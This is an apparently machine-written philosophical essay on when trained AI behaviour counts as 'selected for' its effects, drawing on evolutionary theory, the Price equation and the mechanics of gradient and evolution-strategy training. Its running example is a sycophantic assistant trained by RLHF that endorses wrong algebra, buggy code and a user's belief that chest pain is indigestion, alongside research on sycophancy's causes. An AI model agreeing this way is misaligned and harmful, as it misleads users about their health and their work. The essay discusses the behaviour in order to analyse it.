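# When is a trained behaviour selected for its effects across different deployment environments?

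## What does it mean to say that a behaviour was selected for its effects?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chat assistants acquire most of their behaviour through training. A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that computes its responses from the text it receives and from billions of numbers called weights. In training, developers run the model on many inputs, score its outputs, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights gradually so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. Early on, the score usually measures how well the model predicts the next word of existing texts. Later, people or automatic checks judge how good whole responses are. The training distribution consists of the inputs, tasks and scoring rules, and how often each occurs.

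Deployment is the use of the trained model. Developers usually keep the weights fixed during deployment, so conversations with users do not change them. One model may be used in many deployment environments, which differ in their inputs, tools, users and consequences, and it carries the dispositions it acquired in training into all of them. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a behaviour is what the model does when it acts on that tendency.

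People who work on AI often say that training "selects for" whatever it makes more frequent. The phrase comes from evolutionary biology, where philosophers use it more narrowly. In their sense, a trait can spread under selection without being selected *for*. This distinction is useful for trained systems too, because a behaviour that earned high scores for one reason may have quite different effects once people use the model.

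### An assistant that agrees

Suppose a company trains an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like a given response, and then train the assistant to produce responses with higher predicted scores. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the opinion in the message, even when that opinion is wrong, agreement scores well and the assistant agrees more often.

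The company then offers the assistant for tutoring, code review and medical questions. The assistant approves a pupil's faulty algebra and a programmer's change that contains a bug. When someone has decided that their chest pain is only indigestion, it says that this sounds right.

Researchers call the tendency sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when doing so conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. In one route the paper describes, a bias among data labellers enters the learned reward, and training on that reward amplifies it. The bias can be modest. Sharma and colleagues, whose results *PARROT* (2025) summarises, analysed roughly 15,000 pairwise comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised a response's probability of being chosen by about 6%.

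Researchers dispute how much of the sycophancy in real assistants comes from this route. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Perez and colleagues introduced sycophancy in 2022 as a systematic bias resulting from RLHF. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three model families and concluded that preference training plays a secondary role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three preference datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the largest margins were often where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can also affect how often a model agrees without containing any visible agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model's rate of agreement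 closely tracked the relative rates of the two "teacher" models that had generated its preference data, although each example looked neutral.

The agreeing assistant is therefore a simplified case, in which we assume that raters' approval is the cause. We have yet to say when a behaviour with such a cause counts as selected for its effects.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for* in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and illustrated the difference with a child's toy. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels separated by two perforated layers, the upper with larger holes. The small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. All the balls start at the top, and after the toy is shaken, every red ball is at the bottom.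 There was selection *of* small balls and also selection *of* red balls. But there was selection *for* smallness only, because size caused the balls to fall through and colour made no difference.

For living things the measure of success is fitness, roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives the two definitions in these terms:

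- There is selection *of* trait T when individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.
- There is selection *for* trait T when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population.

One can test for the causal relation by asking what would have happened to a ball with only one of the two properties. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, while a small blue one would have reached the bottom. As Artiga points out, the test cannot separate being red from being coloured, because no ball could be red without having a colour. In the assistant's case, suppose that agreeing responses also happened to be longer, and that raters cared nothing for length. Training would then produce selection of long responses, but selection for agreement. To check this, one would give the raters short responses that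 agree and long ones that do not.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can favour one trait over another that always accompanies it. Every animal that pumps blood with a heart also makes a thumping noise, so they held that selection takes both traits or neither. Favouring one, they argued, would require either a mind doing the selecting or general laws about which traits win, and neither exists in nature. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection-for is a causal relation, which biologists can investigate like any other, by asking how well an animal would do if its heart pumped silently or thumped without pumping. His opponents accept this method for finding out whether the whisky or the ice makes a drinker tipsy. They also grant that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success, so they have little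 ground left for denying selection-for. The same reply applies to training, where the algorithm that changes the weights, like natural selection, does not understand causes.

Sober replies that Fodor left out the environment when he argued that there are no laws of selection. Theory can predict which trait will be favoured in a particular kind of population and surroundings, but nobody should expect a law that small size beats large size everywhere. The surroundings include weather, predators and even the organism's other traits. Likewise, a claim that training selected for agreement must specify the environment, which here means the messages, raters and scoring rule used in training.

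Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects to the toy as a picture of selection because it only filters balls and never multiplies them. He built a simulation in which a blue ball makes two copies of itself each generation and a red ball of the same size makes one. By the seventh generation there were 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. No balls had been filtered out, yet there was selection for colour and none for size. So the distinction applies beyond the toy, wherever a property of the variants makes some more successful than others.

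Sober's definition of an adaptation connects selection for a trait to the trait's effects. Trait T is an adaptation for doing X if T evolved because there was selection for T, and there was selection for T because having T caused X. In the assistant's case, T is the disposition to agree and X is winning the raters' approval. Saying that a behaviour "was selected for its effects" is shorthand for this claim. On this definition, a disposition may be present because of one effect and still have any number of others.

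### Functions as selected effects

Philosophers have used the same idea to explain functions. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two difficulties. First, if Z must actually result from X, it is hard to see how a diseased heart that cannot pump could still have the function of pumping. Second, the condition that X is there because it does Z is met by some things that have no such function. If a man grips a pole and the current running through him stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so the formula wrongly implies that letting the current through is the function of his grip.

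Later versions dropped the demand that the item actually do Z and specified the history more closely. Ruth Millikan published hers in a 1984 book and roughly restated it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989). On her account, an item has a proper function F if it is a reproduction of earlier items that did F partly because of properties it inherited from them, and if it exists because they did F. An item can also derive a function from the device that produced it, if the device normally does its own job by producing such items. For Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. On both accounts, a selected effect is something past instances did that helps explain why the present ones exist.

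A trait's effects can help explain why the trait exists today. The philosopher of biology Garson shows this with zebra stripes. On the leading theory, tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. In the past, stripes kept flies off, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. This doesn't require backward causation, because the stripes that deterred flies came before the stripes being explained.

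The trait being explained doesn't have to be universal, either. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1% of males mimic females, and Garson still counts these males' unusual features as having functions. Similarly, a model's disposition can have a function even if the model rarely expresses it.

This account distinguishes a trait's functions from its side effects. Stripes also make zebras easy for tourists to photograph, but that is not a function of stripes if being photographed never helped zebras leave more young. The account also allows for malfunction. Garson explains that a trait's function depends on its history, so a trait can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. If a zebra's coat developed badly, its stripes might be too faint to deter flies, but deterring flies would still be their function.

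Because this account relies on history, two physically identical things can differ in function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that comes together by cosmic accident, and she accepts that the double's heart has no proper function, since it has no ancestry. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights matched the assistant's purely by chance would agree just as often, but its agreement would have no function. Many readers find that hard to accept, and some philosophers instead define functions by what a part does now. But whether a behaviour was selected is a question about its history.

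On some accounts, the history of selection need not involve genes and offspring. Millikan includes learned behaviours among the things with proper functions. Garson describes an infant whose piercing cry attracts its father's attention more reliably than a softer one. The father's response reinforces the piercing cry over the softer one, and Garson holds that this is enough to give the piercing cry a new function, although nothing reproduces. An assistant whose agreement wins approval looks much like the infant. Whether its agreement was also selected for its effects depends on what selection requires and on how training changes a model.

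### Three readings of the question

Asked of the agreeing assistant, the question whether its behaviour was selected for its effects across deployment environments can mean at least three things.

**Was agreement selected for an effect it had in training?** It was, provided that training of this kind counts as selection. The question is about what happened while the weights were changing. By stipulation, the disposition would not have grown, or not nearly as much, if the raters had been indifferent to agreement and everything else had been the same. The answer is much less certain for an actual commercial assistant, because the evidence on sycophancy is conflicting.

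**Was it selected for effects that it has only in deployment?** When the assistant agrees with pupils, they may enjoy hearing that they are right and come back for more lessons, which profits the company. But if no pupil used the assistant before its weights were fixed, pupils' return cannot have helped to shape those weights, even though someone looking only at the finished product might well think it explains the behaviour. The answer is less simple when developers collect users' reactions and train the next version on them, as OpenAI had done before it withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in 2025.

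**Does an effect selected in training remain the behaviour's function when conditions change?** When a deployed model answers a person's question about chest pain, nobody scores the answer. A zebra in a zoo without flies is in a comparable position. Its stripes have no flies to deter, but they are not defective, and it would be strange to say that they lost their function when the zebra arrived. It is harder to say whether the same holds for a disposition that, after training, is only ever used outside the conditions that produced it.

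The answers can differ. If the assistant's weights are fixed and it gets no feedback from use, agreement may have been selected for winning raters' approval and not for bringing pupils back, though winning approval is arguably still its function in all three lines of work. If the company then retrains the assistant on pupils' ratings alone, agreement's effects on pupils become part of its selection history, but its effects on programmers still do not. The harm that agreement does cannot establish what it was selected for or what its function is. When the assistant reassures someone who should see a doctor, the disposition may be working as it did when the raters rewarded it, in which case the delayed diagnosis is a side effect rather than a malfunction.

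## Why is selection said to require variation within a shared environment?

Sober's definition of selection for compares organisms that have a trait with organisms that have one of the alternatives. We learn little about the trait from this comparison if the two groups lived in very different conditions. The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon therefore includes the environment in his definition of selection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, he defines natural selection as differential reproduction due to differential fitness within a common selective environment. This means that some variants must leave more offspring than others because they are fitter in an environment they all share.

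Brandon treats fitness as a propensity. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring one should expect from it, given its characteristics and environment. The number it actually leaves may be higher or lower, since even a well-camouflaged moth may die on its first night.

### Fast growth and leaded soil

Brandon explains the definition with two imaginary cases. The first is an example of natural selection in an annual plant that grows in dense patches where sunlight is scarce. One genotype grows faster after germination than the other, so it shades its neighbours, gathers more energy, and produces more flowers, pollen and seeds.

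In the other case, two genotypes grow and reproduce equally well in the same soil. Their seeds scatter at random over a patchwork of clean soil and lead-contaminated soil, which stunts both equally. By chance, one genotype ends up mostly on the contaminated soil, so the other leaves more seeds. Brandon counts this as a type of drift, a departure from the expected result through chance, and not as natural selection.

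With invented numbers, the lead case might have five plants of genotype A and five of genotype B. A plant of either genotype makes 10 seeds in leaded soil and 90 in clean soil. Four of the five A plants grow in leaded soil, and four of the five B plants grow in clean soil.

| Genotype | In leaded soil | In clean soil | Total seeds | Average per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 plants, 10 seeds each | 1 plant, 90 seeds | 130 | 26 |
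| B | 1 plant, 10 seeds | 4 plants, 90 seeds each | 370 | 74 |

B looks almost three times as fertile as A, but within each soil the two are equally fertile. If each seed is equally likely to land in either soil, this exact split occurs about once in forty trials. With hundreds of plants, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance, and one would look for something that steers the genotypes into different soils.

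The same mistake is possible with the agreeing assistant. If lenient raters happened to score most of its agreeing responses and strict raters scored most of the others, the agreeing responses would have a higher average score even if no rater cared about agreement. Some training algorithms partly avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same message.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

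Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is a parent's trait value. Here it is 1 for a B plant and 0 for an A plant, so the average, z̄, is the share of B plants, 0.50.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average between parents and offspring.
- w is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and w̄ is its average over all parents, here 50.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of offspring number and trait value: the average of w × z, minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
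- E(w Δz) is the average over parents of w times Δz, where Δz is the difference between the average trait value of a parent's offspring and the parent's own. It is zero if offspring exactly resemble their parents, as we assume here.

In the lead case, B's 370 seeds count fully and A's count as zero, so the average of w × z across the ten plants is 37. Subtracting 50 × 0.50 leaves a covariance of 12. Dividing by 50 gives 0.24, so the equation correctly predicts that B's share will rise from 0.50 to 0.74.

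In the leaded soil, every plant leaves 10 seeds, so the covariance between genotype and seed number is zero. It is also zero in the clean soil, where every plant leaves 90. The pooled covariance of 12 comes entirely from the difference between the soils, because B makes up 20% of the plants in the leaded soil and 80% in the clean soil.

Biologists often call the covariance term the selection term, but the equation holds whatever made some parents more prolific. If all ten plants had stood in the same soil, and fast growers had made 74 seeds and slow ones 26, the equation would have given the same 0.24. Fast growth would keep helping in later years, whereas in the lead case, B would have no expected advantage if the seeds scattered at random again. This is why Brandon holds that only the growth case could lead to adaptation.

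Pooling the soils can even make the worse type look better. Suppose A does slightly better in both soils, producing 12 seeds to B's 10 on lead and 100 to B's 90 on clean ground. If the plants are distributed as before, A averages 29.6 seeds and B still averages 74. B's share rises to about 0.71, although A produces more seeds than B in the same soil.

The equation also shows why selection needs variation. If all the plants had the same genotype, z would not vary and the covariance would be zero, even if their yields differed between soils. Likewise, an unchanged model may please its users more in tutoring than in code review without selection between the two settings.

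Biologists deal with the problem of pooling by growing different genotypes in a "common garden", where they control conditions as far as possible and correct statistically for the rest. Desmond explains in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* that these experiments minimise environmental variation so that researchers can attribute the remaining differences to genes.

### What makes an environment shared

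Outside the garden, no two organisms live in exactly the same conditions. If selection needs a common environment, one might object, then it never happens. To see how Brandon can answer this, we need three notions of environment from his 1990 book *Adaptation and Environment*, which Jeler (2024), in *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection*, sets out:

- The external environment is everything outside the organisms, living or not.
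- The ecological environment consists of the factors that affect how many offspring a given type can expect to leave.
- The selective environment consists of the factors that affect the competing types differently, and so affect their fitness relative to each other.

Jeler imagines two types of plant, X and Y, on a hill whose south side gets more sun. Suppose X makes 60 seeds and Y makes 40 on the south side, while X makes 30 and Y makes 20 on the north side. The hill contains two ecological environments, because both types make fewer seeds in the shade, but only one selective environment, because X makes 1.5 times as many seeds as Y on both sides. If X did slightly better than Y in the sun and far better in the shade, the hill would contain two selective environments.

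Brandon replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that explanations by natural selection need only a consistent order of fitness among the competing types, even though their exact fitnesses may vary from place to place. He points to the many field studies that found such an order, and adds that one type could not keep increasing for generations without it.

This standard is looser than the one for the hill. If X is slightly better in the sun and far better in the shade, the ratio changes but the order stays the same. The order can be enough to tell which type selection favours, but we need the size of the difference to predict how fast that type will spread.

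A constant order of fitness does not guarantee a fair comparison. In the original lead case, the genotypes are equally fit within each soil, so the lead does not affect their relative fitness and is not part of the selective environment. In the version where A is slightly better, the order is the same in both soils, but A still declines relative to the other genotype. Both comparisons are unfair because the genotypes were exposed to the two soils in different proportions. "Sharing an environment" therefore requires that the order of fitness hold across the conditions and that the variants be evenly exposed to them, unless one compares the variants condition by condition.

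Desmond gives another reason not to require a uniform environment. He argues that every natural environment varies, and that even a label such as "mountainous" covers a changing pattern of altitude, vegetation, competitors and prey. A biologist comparing two varieties of wolf can ignore small fluctuations in iron, because both cope with them equally well. For some bacteria, the same fluctuations might determine which type does better. Whether an environment counts as shared depends on which variants are being compared.

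### Moths in a mixed wood

Even an environment that varies in ways that matter to the variants can count as one environment if each organism samples enough of it. In *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, Brandon discusses a puzzle posed by the philosopher John Beatty. A wood contains 40% light trees and 60% dark ones. Light and dark moths land on them at random, and birds eat the moths that stand out. One year, by chance, dark moths land on light trees more often than expected, so the light moths increase. Beatty found it hard to say whether this was selection or drift, because the birds caught the dark moths for being conspicuous where they sat, yet dark moths were better camouflaged in the wood as a whole.

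Brandon compares this with the problem of deciding which class of events to use when assigning a probability. A coin toss belongs to many classes, such as tosses of this coin, tosses of any coin, and tosses made on a Tuesday. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's rule was to choose the broadest homogeneous class, one in which no subdivision changes the probability, except subdividing by the outcome itself. Brandon similarly treats a region as one selective environment if no subdivision, other than by outcome, changes the relative fitness of the competing types.

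Brandon argues that the whole wood is a single selective environment if the two kinds of tree are randomly mixed and neither form of moth prefers one kind. Dividing the wood by tree colour confuses fitness with a moth's prospects at one moment. Over its life a moth lands on many trees, and its chances depend on how well it matches the average background that its own movements create. If the wood is a single environment, what happened that year was a combination of selection and drift.

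A plant cannot average over its surroundings in this way, so for the annual *Erigeron annuus*, two spots 5 millimetres apart may be different selective environments. Even for moths, a wood contains several environments if its patches have different mixtures of trees and are at least as large as a moth's usual range. A disposition to agree is more like a moth than a plant, because the same weights process every kind of message in training.

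Brandon also insists that selection be judged over the whole life cycle. Suppose dark moths survive bird predation twice as often as light ones, while light larvae survive twice as often as dark larvae. The two forms then reproduce equally, and Brandon concludes that there is no natural selection between them. He concedes that it is tempting to see selection here, because the birds hunt in the same way whether or not the larvae differ.

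### Habitat choice and compound selection

The conclusion about the lead case depends on chance having put the genotypes in different soils. It would change if a trait of the organisms put them there. Brandon calls this habitat choice, and Jeler explains it with an adapted example. An insect species has two types, A and B. The insects lay their eggs on one of two plant species, and the larvae stay where they hatch. Larvae of both types survive better on one of the plants, and the two types do equally well when they are on the same plant. But 80% of type A lay their eggs on the better plant, compared with 50% of type B.

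Suppose that 60% of larvae survive on the better plant and 20% on the worse. Then 52% of A's larvae survive overall, compared with 40% of B's. As in the lead case, the variants do equally well within each habitat. Brandon still counts this as selection, because A's preference causes its advantage. The shared environment is the whole area containing both plants. If only one of the plants grew there, the preference would make no difference. So a covariance of zero within each habitat does not rule out selection, and we have to find out how the variants came to be in their habitats.

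A different complication arises when organisms stay in one patch for life but their offspring spread to others. Jeler cites T. McNeilly's 1968 study of the grass *Agrostis tenuis* in a valley with an abandoned copper mine. On the contaminated soil, selection strongly favours plants that tolerate copper. On the surrounding soil, it favours normal plants, though more weakly, and the wind carries genes between the two areas. Brandon calls such cases compound selection, which combines selection within each environment with the distribution of organisms among environments.

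Both components affect the result. In an invented example, a tolerant plant makes 90 seeds on contaminated soil and 45 on clean soil, while a normal plant makes 10 and 55. If both types scatter their seeds in the same way, tolerant plants make more seeds on average when more than one seed in nine lands on contaminated soil. They could therefore become more common in a valley where most of the soil is clean, even though selection on clean soil is against them.

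### Environments or populations?

Millstein (2014), in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, argues that the population should determine where selection takes place, whether or not its surroundings are uniform. She begins with a 1950s dispute about the grove snail, whose shell may be pink, brown or yellow. Thrushes find it harder to spot snails that match their background. Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard, who studied the snails in England, avoided sites with mixed vegetation because they reasoned that the effects of selection would tend to cancel out in a colony spread over several backgrounds. Maxime Lamotte included such colonies in his work in France.

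Millstein holds that Brandon's definitions cannot settle who was right, because they don't say where to draw the boundaries between environments. She imagines a patchwork of seven areas with three background colours, in which some snails move among several areas and others never leave one. The patchwork could be counted as seven environments, one for each area, as a single environment, or as three, one for each set of areas that the same snails use. The choice affects what biologists should predict. If animals often move between areas, the variant that does best on average should take over. If they stay put, each area may end up with its own variant.

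Millstein's solution is to identify the population first. She defines a population as members of the same species that interact in surviving or reproducing, and she bounds it at the largest group whose members interact much more with each other than with outsiders. Garson also defines populations by interaction. On Millstein's view, the selective environment extends as far as the population does. Plants on either side of a soil boundary may interbreed and compete for water, light and root space. Millstein thinks it makes no sense to say that these plants are undergoing two separate selection processes, because they are all part of the same struggle for existence.

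Jeler accepts part of this criticism. He says Brandon's rules do give an answer for the snails, because free movement merges the areas that a group of snails uses. But applying them requires knowing which snails move where, so the rules presuppose a way of telling populations apart.

Jeler denies that it follows from this that each population undergoes a single selection process. Organisms also struggle against their surroundings, as Darwin said of a plant at the edge of a desert, and this struggle differs from patch to patch. Millstein gives no reason to count only the organisms' interactions with each other. As a compromise, Jeler proposes that claims about selection concern a group with roughly even rates of interaction, though not necessarily the largest such group. The copper-tolerant and normal grasses would then undergo one selection process on the contaminated soil and another on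 the clean soil.

Millstein also notes that biologists who study plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different conditions, routinely speak of selection across varied environments. Jeler considers three genotypes whose members each spend their lives in one of two kinds of patch. One genotype specialises in the first kind, another specialises in the second, and members of the third, plastic genotype develop whichever form suits the patch they land in. In each kind of patch, the plastic genotype does as well as the local specialist and better than the other specialist, so it does best overall. As with habitat choice, Jeler holds that the plastic genotype is adapted to the patchiness and that the whole patchwork is its selective environment.

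By Brandon's minimum standard, the patchwork is a shared environment for comparing the plastic genotype with either specialist, because the plastic genotype never does worse than the specialist. But it is not a shared environment for comparing the two specialists, because which one does better depends on the patch.

Much of the dispute is about how to count selection processes. For the grass, both sides would base their predictions on the same facts about how each type does on each soil and how seeds and pollen spread. The choice of description matters more when we ask what a trait was selected for. "Selection favoured copper tolerance in the valley" may be true on average but false of most of the ground. Describing selection soil by soil shows where tolerance was favoured, which is a good reason to keep Brandon's requirement for explaining traits, even though applying it means identifying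 populations first.

### Which part of the environment matters

Even when a trait has spread in a shared environment, we may not know which feature of the environment was responsible. Glymour (2014), in *Adaptation, Adaptation to, and Interactive Causes*, argues that calling a trait an adaptation to a particular condition explains more than calling it an adaptation only if the condition and the trait interact in causing fitness. That is, the trait's effect on fitness must depend on the condition.

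His example is a population of ants of two types, one of which resists damp soil while the other is slightly better at gathering seeds. The number of daughter queens that a colony sends out is

W = 20 + 3P + 2E₁ − 2E₂P

where P is 1 for the resistant type and 2 for the non-resistant type, E₁ is the lowest winter soil temperature on a scale from 0 to 5, and E₂ is soil moisture on a similar scale. Subtracting the resistant type's output from the other's leaves 3 − 2E₂. Temperature has dropped out, so as long as both types have the same temperature, it cannot change which of them is fitter. Moisture can, and above 1.5 the resistant type wins.

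At a temperature of 4 and a moisture of 1, the resistant ants send out 29 queens and the others 30. If the temperature falls to 1, the numbers become 23 and 24. The relative gap is slightly wider, so resistance is lost slightly faster. If the moisture rises to 4 instead, the resistant ants send out 23 queens and the others 18, so resistance spreads. In the wet valley, resistance is therefore an adaptation to moisture, and winter temperature does not explain why it spread.

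Uneven exposure can again be misleading. If all the resistant ants are where the temperature is 5 and all the others are where it is 0, with a moisture of 1 throughout, the resistant ants win by 31 to 22, although they would lose by one queen under equal conditions. If chance placed them there, Glymour calls the result drift. If some other behaviour led the resistant ants to the warm sites, selection favoured that behaviour and resistance merely spread with it. In Sober's terms, this is selection of resistance but not selection for it.

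Glymour nevertheless thinks that selection doesn't require shared conditions. Individual ants may live in very different soils, and an observer could not detect that moisture matters without such differences. A common environment might still mean that every ant has the same chance of each condition, but he doubts that selection requires even this. He imagines resistant queens that also tend to choose drier sites. When the temperature is 2 everywhere, they average 24.33 new colonies, while the others settle at random and average 20. Selection favours the resistant type, partly because its queens are more likely to settle in drier sites.

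Brandon's treatment of habitat choice can accommodate these ants, because both types live in the same valley and could settle in any of its sites. Glymour does not claim to have found the one correct meaning of "adaptation to". He says that one could also require conditions to be evenly distributed over the types, though this would mean recognising far fewer adaptations to particular conditions. He and Brandon also disagree about how much detail an explanation of adaptation needs. In *Causally Modeling Adaptation to the Environment*, Anderson (2019) offers a new argument for Brandon's view that such an explanation must specify the types' fitness in each selective environment and how individuals are distributed among those environments, and finds Glymour's reasons for limiting that view problematic.

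### What survives of the requirement

The requirement is most defensible as a rule about comparison. The variants must have had the same range of conditions open to them, though those conditions may vary a great deal. If the variants ended up in different conditions, a difference in their success is selection only insofar as their own traits caused it, either by leading them to better conditions or by helping them once there. This rule excludes the lead case, which neither Millstein nor Glymour argues is selection, but allows for habitat choice.

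If the order of fitness among variants is the same in every environment, we can generalise a claim about selection to each of them. Suppose that raters reward the assistant for agreeing with opinions about films, while an automatic check penalises it for agreeing with wrong algebra. Agreement might still score better on average and become more common in both settings, as copper tolerance might in a mostly clean valley. "Training selected for agreement" would then be true of the mixture as a whole but false of the algebra problems. If some variants agreed about films and corrected the algebra, they could score better than both constant agreement and constant correction, much as the plastic genotype outdoes the specialists.

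## Where does variation occur in gradient-based training?

Selection can favour an assistant that agrees about films but corrects wrong algebra only if that variant exists and competes with others. Different variants of a plant can grow in the same field, but a developer usually trains one model with one set of weights. Whether anything varies during training, and what varies, depends on the training procedure.

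### Supervised learning computes a slope

In supervised learning, every input comes with a target output, such as the word that actually follows in an existing text. The model computes a score for each possible next word. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the target. It is usually the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so a target with probability 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61.
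2. Working backwards through the model's calculations, the algorithm finds how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient.
3. The algorithm moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss: θ_new = θ − η∇L. Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

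The training algorithm calculates what a small change to each weight would do, for billions of weights at once. It never runs the model with different weights to see whether it performs better. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes such methods as updating a single list of parameters "without tracking any variant parameter values".

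The training examples vary, and developers usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of them. But this only varies what the same weights are trained on, as when a gardener grows one genotype in several soils. Different responses also don't compete. If the target text agrees with a user, the algorithm pushes up the score of that text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so the push is strongest for responses the model would hardly ever have given by itself.

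An assistant can learn to agree by imitating examples of agreement, even if training never compares agreeing with disagreeing. A comparison may have happened earlier, if developers chose those examples because raters preferred them to others.

### Policy gradients compare responses

Reinforcement learning has no target text. The model has a policy, which gives each possible response to an input a probability, and the algorithm uses the model's own responses to improve it. In policy-gradient methods, one step looks like this:

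1. The model draws one or more responses at random according to its policy.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, to get the response's advantage.
4. It changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The weights change by the learning rate η times the average of A(y)∇log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to input x and A(y) is the advantage of y.

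Training that rewards sampled responses does produce variants. The assistant may agree with a message in one sample and disagree in another, and the two responses receive different rewards. But both come from the same weights and differ because sampling is random. The successful response also does not reproduce, and it affects later responses only through the change it causes in the weights.

### Evolution strategies compare weights

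Evolution strategies add noise to a model's weights, whereas policy gradients add it to the model's actions, as Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm makes many copies of the model, adds a different random perturbation to each copy's weights, and measures the reward each copy earns. It then moves the original weights by the average of the perturbations, each multiplied by its copy's reward.

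Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.0. A copy with a weight of 2.1 earns a reward of 0.6, and a copy with a weight of 1.9 earns 0.5. The estimated slope is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2.05. Neither copy had that value, and the algorithm discards both. The next generation consists of new copies with weights perturbed around 2.05.

On average, this update follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, E[F(θ + σε)], where F is the reward for a set of weights, ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. The smoothed objective is the average reward in a neighbourhood of θ, so it is low when all the nearby weights have low rewards, even if the reward at θ itself is high.

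The smaller the perturbations, the closer this comes to ordinary gradient training. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) similarly proved, in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, that training by random mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise in the limit of small mutations. The average over many independent runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. So a procedure that tests variants can, on average, change the weights in the same way as one that doesn't.

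Different weights do not guarantee usefully different behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take one particular action whatever was on the screen. They had to make the networks more sensitive to small differences in the image.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of search to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies at a time. Researchers had long assumed that models with billions of weights were too large for it. Each copy always chose its most probable next word, so every difference in reward came from the weights. The task was to make a target number from given numbers using arithmetic, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One model with 3 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the problems before training, 32.5% after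 the best of the reinforcement learning runs, and 60.5% after evolution strategies.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found evolution strategies competitive with reinforcement learning, but reports that they moved the weights about 1,000 times as far and eroded the model's earlier skills. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers have not established that the larger movement causes the forgetting. Still, the two methods can leave a real model in different states, despite the equivalence for small mutations.

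### How fast does a better response spread?

For policy gradients, we can calculate how quickly a rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Suppose a model can respond to a message only by agreeing or disagreeing. It agrees with probability p, and agreeing earns d more reward than disagreeing. The average reward is then pd higher than the reward for disagreeing, so the advantage of agreeing is d − pd, or (1 − p)d.

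Evolutionary game theory describes how types spread in a population with the replicator equation. A type's share grows at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. Here that gives

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)d

This is also the covariance between agreeing and reward, which the Price equation's selection term measures. With p = 0.2 and d = 1, the rate is 0.16.

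Policy-gradient training that uses Amari's natural gradient follows this equation exactly. Let z be the score for agreeing minus the score for disagreeing. The probability p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, so the slope of the average reward with respect to z is p(1 − p)d. The natural gradient divides this slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in z affects the response probabilities. Here the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so z grows at the rate d, and p grows at the rate p(1 − p)d.

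The plain gradient leaves out the division. The score for agreeing rises at p(1 − p)d and the score for disagreeing falls equally fast, so z grows at 2p(1 − p)d. The probability of agreeing therefore grows at 2p²(1 − p)²d. The general equation in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* by Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) gives the same rate when there are two responses.

| Probability of agreeing | Natural gradient (replicator equation) | Plain softmax gradient |
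|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0512 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The learning rate multiplies all these numbers, so only comparisons within a column matter. When p drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the replicator rate falls to about 1/25 of its value, while the plain rate falls to less than 1/600. A rare response therefore spreads very slowly under the plain gradient, even if it is much better.

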